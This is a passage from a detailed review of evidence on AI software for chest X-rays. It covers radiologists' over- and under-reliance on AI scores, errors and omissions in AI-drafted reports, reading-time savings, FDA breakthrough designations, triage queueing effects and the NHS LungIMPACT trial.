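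Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from the software than others who were equally accurate, which makes sense because people who know when they are likely to be wrong can judge when to take advice. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than others who were equally well calibrated. But the differences are about half a percentage point of accuracy, and neither was statistically significant in a subgroup of 140 radiologists that roughly matches Yu and colleagues' sample. A hospital therefore could not use them to choose who gets the software.

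*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, similarly found that whether the AI was correct and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand had the most consistent effects. Yu and colleagues suggest that each hospital may have to test its radiologists individually, with and without the software, on X-rays like its own. At Martin's error rates, though, a test of a few dozen X-rays could not reliably distinguish a radiologist who does slightly better with the software from one who does slightly worse.

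### What changes after years of use

Radiologists in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer, and they don't have years to learn how the software behaves. The best record of use on real patients is for chest CT scans, not X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large American health system as it introduced software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The software moves suspicious scans up the worklist and displays an orange alert with a heat map over the suspected clot.

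Overall, radiologists agreed with the software on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot on 2% to 3% of the scans that the software had not flagged.

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or that they stopped checking them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. The right rejection rate depends on how many flags are false, and the study has no independent check of whether each scan showed a clot. In pooled research that the paper cites, this kind of software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. If 150 of every 1,000 scans showed a clot, software with those figures would raise 132 correct flags and 119 false ones. A radiologist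 who rejected only 12% of the flags would accept many false ones. With a specificity of 97%, only about one flag in six would be false, and a 12% rejection rate would be nearly right.

Under the same assumptions, radiologists appear to have done better on the unflagged scans. Software with a sensitivity of 88% would leave 18 clots among the 749 unflagged scans, or 2.4%. Radiologists diagnosed clots on a similar share of these scans, so they may have still caught most of the clots the software missed. This evidence is weak because the share of scans with clots is a guess and some of the radiologists' extra diagnoses were probably wrong. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the software had not flagged. On 54% of these repeat scans, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot, either because the first diagnosis was wrong or because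 treatment had dissolved the clot.

Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts to open them agreed with 91% of the flags, compared with 81% both for those who hovered over 8% and for those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the low group was ignoring the software and the high group was checking it. A hospital that monitored only the agreement rate could not tell these two groups apart.

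Patients were about as likely to die within 30 days, 90 days or a year as before the software was introduced. This rules out a large change in deaths, but not extra bleeding from unnecessary treatment, which the researchers plan to study.

### Attempts to improve the response

A common suggestion is that radiologists should form their own opinion before seeing the software's. This protects against a missing mark because the radiologist has already searched the image, and in the opening example it would reduce the 17 misses towards 4.5. Agarwal and colleagues included a version of this, in which 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays alone and then again with the software's scores. The estimates of automation neglect come from this group and another that read each X-ray with and without AI, weeks apart, so reading first doesn't seem to eliminate neglect. It could make neglect worse if people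 are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Reading first also requires a full reading of every X-ray, which limits any time saved.

Showing the software's confidence hasn't been enough either. Every radiologist in that experiment saw a probability instead of a plain yes or no, so they could have discounted the uncertain scores, but they did worse when they saw those scores. A hospital might do better to hide scores in the middle of the range. Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, has proposed a related rule, described earlier, under which clinicians see the output only when they are unsure.

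Even after training, the radiologists gave CheXpert's scores about a quarter of the weight they seemed to deserve, though only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Before they began, they learned how CheXpert worked and how it had compared with other radiologists, studied 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer questions correctly. The training may still have helped somewhat, since there was no untrained group for comparison. Paying some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that the mistakes did not come from a lack of effort.

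The training also lacked prompt feedback on the radiologist's own cases, which might matter more and which radiologists rarely get in ordinary work. If a hospital sent each radiologist a monthly list of their disagreements with the software, along with the results of any later CT scans, they could learn which of its errors to expect. None of these studies tested this.

Explanations may get people to check the X-ray more closely. Half of Han and colleagues' participants could open a card describing where on the X-ray to check for fluid and what it would look like. When the AI's advice was wrong, their eyes moved between the advice and the image 8.5 times per X-ray, compared with 6.0 for participants without the card, and they looked at the image for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. They rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2%. Han and colleagues don't treat this difference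 as evidence of better diagnosis, and with 28 people in each group it could easily be due to chance.

Other research is less encouraging. The review on human–AI interaction describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not restore it. Many explanations for imaging software are heat maps of the areas that influenced its answer, and on chest X-rays these often highlight the wrong place. A card that directs the reader back to the image is probably more useful than a picture that seems to confirm the software's answer, but neither can direct a radiologist to a cancer that the software hasn't detected.

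Researchers have also tried simple warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students sorted invented tissue samples with an AI's help. Some learned beforehand that it was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest got no figure. Warning people about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. The students had no medical training and the task was artificial, so a hospital can't assume the effect would last through a year of reading X-rays.

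Agarwal and colleagues instead propose combining radiologists and software on only some X-rays. They calculated who should judge each X-ray for airspace opacity, based on the software's score and the weight given to a missed diagnosis. Even when they weighted misses extremely heavily, the calculation assigned only 51% of the X-rays to radiologists, mostly without the software's output, and the rest to the software alone. If radiologists had followed Bayes' rule, reading with the software's score would have been best for many more X-rays.

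When CheXpert's score was close to zero, the software alone was closer to the panel than radiologists who had seen the score. This is the strongest experimental support for Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to divide cases between software and radiologists. But the comparison favours software on these X-rays because nearly all of them have no opacity. A radiologist who cautiously estimates a 10% chance of opacity scores worse than software that estimates 2%, although neither has missed anything. The calculation also covers one finding at a time, while a normal report has to cover them all.

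## How radiologists check and edit AI-drafted reports

The radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities still had to write the report themselves, whereas drafting software writes a report for them to correct and sign. The makers stress that the radiologist stays in control, which would place drafting between software that marks the image and autonomous reporting. The safety of drafting depends on how much of the image the radiologist still searches once there is a draft.

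### From image to text

Most drafting software is a vision-language model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes one that Northwestern University's 12-hospital system used on live cases from November 2023. Its training set contained about 4.2 million X-ray examinations, according to the study's supplement (Huang, 2025).

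The software places the new X-ray on the right half of a square canvas and an earlier X-ray of the same patient on the left. An image encoder divides the canvas into 4,096 patches and converts them into numbers that represent their visual features. A language model receives those numbers and a short prompt that gives the type of X-ray, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the name of the radiologist who will read it. The name presumably helps the draft match the radiologist's usual phrasing.

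The model then writes the report one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the image, the prompt and the words so far. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

P(report) = P(word 1 | image, prompt) × P(word 2 | word 1, image, prompt) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, image, prompt) × …

The Northwestern software usually finished in three seconds. Training makes a model more likely to produce the words radiologists wrote, so it learns what reports usually contain as well as what the images show. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, so the model is likely to write "no pneumothorax" whatever the image looks like, and faint signs of one may not be enough to change that. Radiologists also often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so the model may write "unchanged since the previous X-ray" when it received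 only one image.

### What goes wrong in a draft

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a fever or breathing symptoms. Three chest radiologists graded the drafts and the hospital's own reports without knowing who or what had written them. Each patient also had a same-day CT scan, which showed findings the X-ray report could have mentioned.

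| Who or what wrote the report | Acceptable as written or after minor edits | Contained information the image could not provide | Clear language | Mentioned a nodule or mass when CT showed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 20.5% |
| AIRead | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 36.6% |
| MedGemma | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 26.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 7.1% |
| MedVersa | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 3.6% |
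| Lingshu | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 0.9% |

The percentages in the last column are low in every row because CT shows 4 mm nodules that X-rays rarely show, so the differences between rows are more informative. Lingshu mentioned one of 112 nodules or masses and none of nine pneumothoraces, including a large one in a 26-year-old man, yet the graders found its language clearer than the radiologists'. A radiologist therefore can't judge whether a draft is right by how well it is written.

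AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists on most measures but gave more false alarms. It reported a nodule or mass in 46 of the 366 patients who had none on CT, compared with 11 for the radiologists. The comparison may be unfair to the radiologists, who were covering for striking trainees during part of the study. The affiliations listed on the paper include AIRead's maker, the Korean company Soombit.ai.

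An invented finding is often easy to catch. MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that a 35-year-old man did not have, and a radiologist could check the edge of the lung and delete the sentence. Other invented statements are not about the image. In the 26-year-old's case, MedVersa added a statement about communication with a physician, although it had no information about whether any had taken place. If a radiologist signed that draft without noticing the statement, the record would show a conversation that may never have happened, and the emergency team might not learn of the pneumothorax.

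A draft that refers to earlier images the model never received can also affect the patient's care. If the draft for the 64-year-old smoker calls a shadow "stable," the reader may mistake a new cancer for an old scar. The radiologist can check by opening the earlier X-ray, if there is one. Models that receive earlier images, such as Northwestern's, should make this mistake less often.

Software identifies the side and severity of a finding less reliably than its presence or absence. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, finds them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, according to Palmer (2026) in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain unsupported statements. The share ranged from 5% to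 55% across four models she compared, so an average is little help to a hospital choosing a product.

### Checking a sentence and checking a mark

A box on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, while a sentence such as "small left effusion" gives a rough location. The radiologist has to confirm the side, size and diagnosis separately, which takes longer than reviewing a box, but each is specific enough to check.

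Verifying a draft's text is an efficient way to remove false sentences but a poor way to find omissions, because an omission leaves nothing specific to check. Many drafts contain a reassuring sentence in place of the missing finding, such as "the lungs are clear". A radiologist can test that sentence only by searching both lungs, even though the draft seems to make that search unnecessary. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that the radiologist's job moves from dictating the full report to "making edits, and reviewing statements". *Astra* (2026), which tested a drafting model for CT scans, found a similar shift, with radiologists putting less effort into the first search for abnormalities and more into verifying the text.

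In the Northwestern study, drafts missed some urgent findings. The researchers wrote a program that searched the draft text for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed action, and ran it for about 11 weeks without showing its alerts to clinicians. Radiologists found 33 such cases in 97,651 X-rays, and the program flagged 24. For the other nine, the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so these cases were difficult, but a second opinion would also be most useful in such cases.

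So far, the effect of AI omissions on readers has been tested more clearly in mammography than in report drafting. When AI failed to flag a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% and they spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text could plausibly worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

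A structured layout may help radiologists check the draft, because it has a fixed line for each part of the chest that they have to confirm or change. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* covers a 2026 study of bedside chest X-rays in which structured forms directed readers' eyes towards the image, and forms prefilled by AI made their reports more accurate. But a line that reads "Lungs: normal" can be as easy to accept without checking as a paragraph, particularly when the radiologist has already read dozens of X-rays that day.

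### How much radiologists change

*Clinical validation of a generative artificial intelligence model for chest radiograph reporting* (Hwang, Lee, Lim and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI drafts with radiologists' reports across several settings. It included X-rays of 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health checks and a public collection of outpatient images. The drafts came from KARA-CXR, which combines a program that detects abnormalities with one that writes text. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (June 2026) covers the same study, not a newer one.

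Seven chest radiologists judged whether each report was acceptable. They had radiologists' reports for comparison in every setting except intensive care, and AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives the results:

| | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as written or after minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable as written | 66.8% | 75.7% |
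| Sensitivity for abnormalities that need referral | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity for the same abnormalities | 81.0% | 93.6% |

About a third of the drafts needed some change, and about one in nine needed a major revision or was unacceptable. The radiologists' own reports were almost as likely to need a major revision or be unacceptable. Still, most of the seven radiologists thought the drafts weren't reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

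Other studies found similar acceptance rates, although they tested different models. In one that Hong described to RSNA, chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 drafts without changes. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, cites a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The readers found omissions in 18.5% of the drafts and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. They were grading finished text, though, which is easier than reading the X-ray and taking responsibility for the report.

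Acceptance also changes as radiologists get used to the drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. The share of drafts they signed unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment. They accepted 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Their final reports did not become more accurate as they accepted more drafts, and the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had learned which drafts to trust or had lowered their standards.

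In live use at Northwestern, Huang and colleagues divided the number of words that radiologists added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the draft. The median for chest X-rays was 0.31, or about 12 changes to a 40-word draft. It was twice as high for other X-rays, such as knees and wrists. This suggests that the radiologists were not just signing the drafts, though the measure doesn't separate changes of style from corrections. Deleting the "no" from "no pneumothorax" may save a life, but it counts as fewer changes than replacing "heart size is normal" with "normal heart size".

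### Reading time

AI drafting appeals to radiologists partly because detection software has often failed to save them time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check every alert. Drafts also replace some of the dictation.

The reported savings vary widely. In a study by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays first without drafts and later with them, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) and *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) report smaller tests on CT scans.

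| Study | Images | Time without draft | Time with draft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 23,960 X-rays in live use | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% |
| Hong and colleagues' reader study | 758 chest X-rays | 34 seconds | 20 seconds | 42% |
| Acosta and colleagues | 20 chest CT scans | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 24% |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | A small set of CT scans | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 50% |

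The live study found the smallest saving. Radiologists at work also open earlier images, read the patient's history and deal with interruptions, and a draft doesn't shorten these tasks. Practice may also explain part of the 42% saving, because the radiologists in that study read without drafts first. In the 756-X-ray experiment, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds as the work went on.

The live study by Huang and colleagues was not randomised. It compared X-rays that radiologists reported with the draft against those the same radiologists had reported before they had it. Radiologists selected the draft as a template in their reporting software, so they may have used it more often when it looked good. Radiologists at Northwestern who didn't use the AI showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the faster reporting.

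Radiologists at Northwestern also use AI-drafted CT reports in clinical practice. Carey reports in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* that the drafts made radiologists nearly a quarter more efficient in a study of 52,230 scans.

These figures don't show which part of the work got faster. Typing less while searching the image as before wouldn't put the patient at risk, but a shorter search might. A radiologist can also lose time on a bad draft, and Hong thinks revising one can be more of a burden than writing a report from scratch.

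### Errors left in signed reports

Huang and colleagues looked for mistakes in two ways, first by counting addenda, the corrections radiologists attach to a report after signing it. They found 17 among 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 among 11,980 written before. With counts this small, the true rate could have halved or doubled. Addenda also include only errors that somebody notices, and a missed nodule may go unnoticed for years.

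The second was peer review. Radiologists graded 800 signed reports, half of them of chest X-rays and half written with drafts, without knowing which had used drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy or in how often reports left something out. This is better evidence because the reviewers could see the X-rays. But only 200 of the reports were of chest X-rays and written with drafts. If one report in 200 had a serious omission, the reviewers would have expected to see only one in that group, and they could not have detected a doubling of the rate.

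Acosta and colleagues tested radiologists' checking more directly by planting errors in drafts. They used GPT-4 to draft reports for 20 chest CT scans and to put one to three mistakes, including invented and missing findings, into half of them. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two trainees, edited either these drafts or the standard normal template. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found about eight in the 30 that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates.

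The result is encouraging but weak, because it comes from three people and four of the seven authors work for a2z Radiology AI, the company Rajpurkar co-founded. The reporting software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was right. That would have drawn readers' attention to an invented finding but not to a missing one, which would have looked like normal text. A separate count for planted omissions would have been more useful than the total.

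Two other studies found that drafts improved reports. In Hong's reader study, sensitivity for a widened centre of the chest rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, and for abnormalities of the lung's lining from 77.7% to 87.4%. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it, so each draft had two human checks.

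Drafts can also change a report without adding an obvious error. One image in Hong's reader study showed small spots in the lungs. Without the AI draft, three of the five radiologists described a nodule. The draft called the spots "granulomatous calcifications", the usual remains of an old, healed infection. With the draft, only one radiologist still mentioned a nodule, and the other four used the draft's term. They may have been right, but the wording matters because a doctor is more likely to order a CT scan for a nodule than for a healed scar. The four matching reports may reflect the software's opinion rather than four independent ones.

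Radiologists' own reports also contain errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists reviewed original and AI-generated reports together and found wrong sentences in 11.0% of the original reports and 12.3% of the AI-generated ones.

### Three products and their designations

At least three drafting tools received a breakthrough designation from the FDA in 2026. The first was Cognita CXR, in March. Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice, had bought Cognita a few months earlier. The software examines the whole chest X-ray and drafts a report for a radiologist to finish. Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* that the company's preliminary internal data show an 18% gain in efficiency and 16% to 65% better detection, depending on the finding.

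Aidoc's First Read followed in June. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read's drafts cover more than 100 findings, but according to Palmer, the FDA's breakthrough designation applies only to detecting and describing four life-threatening ones. Aidoc acknowledges that generated reports bring errors and automation bias, and says its product preserves the radiologist's oversight (Hall, *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). In December, Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that clinicians made significantly fewer major errors with First Read in an evaluation of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images.

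Harrison.ai's tool received its FDA Breakthrough Device Designation in November. It uses earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history as well as the new image, which should reduce false comparisons. In the company's pilot study, drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In its internal tests on 14 urgent or important findings, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist had missed when working alone (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*). The 63% figure applies to drafts rather than signed reports, and a radiologist might delete a correct sentence about a faint shadow, just as CheXpert's users gave too little weight to its scores.

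Breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow a company to sell its product. As of late June 2026, the FDA had authorised none of these drafting tools, and Harrison.ai's was still investigational in late November. The FDA could have cleared Cognita's or Aidoc's product between those dates, but Harrison.ai says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received authorisation.

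Radiology practices already use the drafts with patients in research studies approved by ethics boards, Palmer reports. These practices include some owned by Radiology Partners and some that are customers of Aidoc. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units, where clinicians are used to looking at X-rays themselves and may act on a draft before a radiologist signs it.

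Review will be difficult because a draft can contain so many different claims. Blankemeier told Palmer that testing each possible finding separately would be infeasible. Each claim may also include a location, a severity and a change over time. And the software has to avoid false alarms on all of them at once. Suppose it considers 100 findings, its mistakes are independent, and its specificity is 99% for each. The chance that the draft for a normal X-ray contains at least one false finding is

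1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

At a specificity of 99.9% for each finding, the chance is still about 10%. Real mistakes overlap, so the true figures would be lower. Still, accuracy that is excellent for a single-finding detector can produce drafts that need frequent correction.

### When the signature becomes a formality

Supporters of drafting can point out that a radiologist still opens every image, a safeguard ChestLink's users give up, and that evidence from live clinical use shows no increase in errors. Hong worries that radiologists will end up "diluting our expertise by just accepting some mediocre AI generated report". The evidence fits both views because the studies are short and the radiologists knew they were trying something new. In the longer study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the blood-clot software's flags by the second year.

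If radiologists stopped checking drafts, the AI would in effect be reporting autonomously, and less cautiously than Oxipit's ChestLink, which reports only the clearest normal X-rays. Drafting software writes a report for every X-ray. If Hwang and colleagues' figures applied to the earlier example of 1,000 GP X-rays, and all 200 abnormal ones needed referral, unchecked drafts would miss 38 of the 200 and raise 152 false alarms. The cautious autonomous reporter in that example cleared 322 X-rays, two of them wrongly, and radiologists read the other 678.

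Radiologists' own reports in Hwang's study would have missed 81 and raised 51 false alarms, so the unchecked drafts would miss fewer but raise more false alarms. Part of the gap in misses probably comes from findings that radiologists saw and chose not to mention, as in the Danish study. The drafts' false alarms would still do harm, since many of those 152 patients would go on to have CT scans they didn't need.

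A hospital could test whether its own radiologists search X-rays less carefully when they have an AI draft. Northwestern's system logs every draft, the final report and the time taken, so a department with similar records could look for drafts that a radiologist signs unchanged within a few seconds. Speed alone is weak evidence, because an experienced reader may need only a few seconds for a normal X-ray of a healthy 25-year-old. A better test would withhold the draft on a random half of X-rays and compare how often the signed reports mention a nodule. If radiologists report nodules on 5% of X-rays without drafts and 4% with them, they are probably searching less carefully when they have a draft. The hospital would need about 6,700 X-rays in each group to detect that difference reliably, which a large department could collect in a few months.

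## Workload, payment and liability

A hospital that buys AI for chest X-rays wants to treat patients sooner, or get more work from the same staff, at a price it can afford. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested AI triage and report drafting together at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, which reports about 145,000 chest X-rays a year.

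Eight radiologists reported 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week gap, they reported the same X-rays again using Lunit's software, which put the urgent ones at the top of the list, and a reporting tool that turned the findings they accepted into text. The median time per X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and for normal X-rays from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Average turnaround, measured from the start of the reporting session, fell from 876 minutes to 82.

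The turnaround figure is probably a poor measure of the software's effect. If shared equally, 1,054 X-rays come to about 132 per radiologist, or less than four and a half hours' work at two minutes each. Yet the average turnaround in the session without AI was more than 14 hours, so it must have included time spent on other work or breaks. Sridharan and colleagues warn against treating the figure as patient waiting time.

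The saving in reading time is more believable, although the radiologists had seen every X-ray before and the study didn't test their accuracy. They removed at least one of the software's findings from 47% of X-rays and added a finding it had not flagged on 3%. The researchers interpret these changes as a sign of vigilance. Removing a finding shows that the radiologist considered it, but the few additions could mean either that the software missed little or that the radiologists seldom looked for anything it hadn't flagged.

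If radiologists searched the image properly in those 12 seconds, assisted reading would remove much of the reason for autonomous reporting. In the earlier example of 1,000 GP X-rays, software clears 322. Not having to read them saves nearly 11 hours at two minutes each, but only about one hour at 12 seconds each. If the search was not adequate, the hospital is paying a radiologist for a check that gives the patient little protection.

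### What triage does to a queue

The value of triage depends on how long the queue is and how many X-rays the software flags, because triage doesn't make anyone read faster. Thompson, Levine and their FDA colleagues derived this using queueing theory in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023).

In their simplest model, one radiologist reads everything and drops an unflagged X-ray whenever a flagged one arrives. Let t be the average reading time, ρ the share of the radiologist's time that the incoming X-rays fill, and f the share that the software flags. If p is the share of X-rays that show an urgent finding, then

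f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Standard queueing results then give the average waits:

- without triage: t × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)
- flagged X-rays: t × fρ ÷ (1 − fρ)
- unflagged X-rays: t × [1 ÷ ((1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)) − 1]

The table shows the average waits in minutes, assuming a reading time of four minutes and software that flags 18 of every 20 urgent X-rays.

| Radiologist's time filled | X-rays flagged | No triage | Flagged | Unflagged | Urgent X-rays overall |
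|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 36 | 0.4 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 60% | 36 | 4.7 | 83 | 12.5 |

Triage saves an urgent patient about three minutes in the quiet department and more than half an hour in the busy one. Thompson and colleagues also conclude that triage helps most where a department is busy and short of staff. False alarms lengthen the wait for everybody. They do the most harm to the two urgent patients in 20 whom the software misses, who wait 83 minutes in the last row instead of 36.

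This trade-off appeared as early as 2019 in a simulation by Annarumma and colleagues, described in the review *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. The average wait fell from 11.2 days to 2.7 for critical X-rays but rose from 7.5 days to 13 for normal ones. Critical X-rays had been waiting longer than normal ones, so the simulation was improving on a poorly ordered queue.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, built a simulation from the arrival and reading times at a Hamburg hospital. In the simulation, prioritization more than halved the average wait for a pneumothorax but raised the average wait for normal X-rays from 80 minutes to 114. The longest wait for a pneumothorax rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the software missed some and sent them to the back of the list.

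Making the software more sensitive increased the longest wait to 1,293 minutes, because it flagged more X-rays and these were read before the few pneumothoraces it still missed. Capping the waiting time reduced the longest wait to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average.

### Faster reports without faster treatment

The best test of triage on real patients is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers randomised days, not patients. On some days, Qure.ai's qXR software alerted staff to X-rays it scored as abnormal so that they could report them at once. On the others, the X-rays joined the ordinary list. Readers could see the software's marks on all days.

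| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Thirteen hours is a small part of a 46-day path to diagnosis, and most of the delay comes later. English patients referred by a GP typically wait two days for the X-ray report and 15 days for a chest CT. NHS guidance asks for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but 477 of the 13,347 CT scans in the trial were done that quickly.

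By contrast, in an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 when radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious X-rays straight for a CT scan. LungIMPACT changed only the order in which X-rays were read, as the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre points out in its announcement of the results. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to include prioritisation when they install chest X-ray AI for GP patients.

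The result also weakens the argument that autonomous reporting would reduce delays. If software cleared a fifth of the X-rays at these trusts, the 64-year-old smoker might get his report some hours sooner and then wait the same two weeks for a scan. The argument still holds in hospitals where reports take weeks. LungIMPACT can't show whether the software's marks help, because readers in both groups had them.

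Other British evidence is less firm. SHTG (2024), which assesses health technologies for NHS Scotland, reviewed a 12-month evaluation in NHS Grampian, where staff set the software to flag as many X-rays as the cancer pathway could handle. Patients reached CT sooner, but SHTG found the evidence on earlier treatment inconclusive. Woznitza and colleagues describe what appears to be the same evaluation. Average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 in a group of only 68 people with lung cancer. The service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway, so the software's contribution is unclear.

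A second large British study, RADICAL, introduced qXR in three groups of Glasgow hospitals two months apart, so the groups still waiting could serve as a comparison. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports 87,000 X-rays from nine hospitals but gives no results on how soon patients had a CT scan.

*Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026), part of RADICAL, shows how much the software's settings matter. It compared qXR with a panel of radiologists who marked X-rays that looked suspicious for cancer. With the features that radiologists and Qure.ai had chosen, and Qure.ai's thresholds, qXR flagged fewer than half of the suspicious X-rays. Duncan and colleagues then fitted their own formula to Glasgow's X-rays, using four of qXR's scores. One was the tuberculosis score, which was useful because tuberculosis patterns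 overlap with those of suspected cancer.

On a test set with 77 suspicious X-rays, the new formula caught 64 and flagged 24% of all X-rays. When the researchers capped the flags at about 15% to suit the local CT service, it caught 46. The radiologists on the panel had no patient histories or earlier images, so some of the "suspicious" X-rays were probably old scars. Even so, a hospital that used the product as supplied would have had worse triage than it could have achieved using its own data.

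In emergency departments, the benefit may be fewer specialist referrals. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) reports on a Spanish regional hospital that introduced AI for emergency chest X-rays and compared August to December 2025 with the same months of 2024. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 280 (5.5% of X-rays) to 218 (4.2%). CT use hardly changed, at 5.6% and 5.4%, which is some evidence against the concern that AI leads to more scans. But other things may have changed at the hospital between the two years, and the drop in referrals is a benefit only if the roughly 62 patients no longer referred didn't need to see a specialist.

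### What the NHS recommends and what it buys

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, assessed this software in 2023. It listed 13 products for GP patients with suspected lung cancer, including ChestLink, and concluded that all needed more research. Hospitals already using one could continue only with clinician review and as part of an evaluation. NICE found no evidence comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the software at finding lung abnormalities in GP patients, and warned that the software might lengthen reading times. When NICE reviewed the guidance in February 2025, it removed a product no longer on sale and left the recommendations unchanged.

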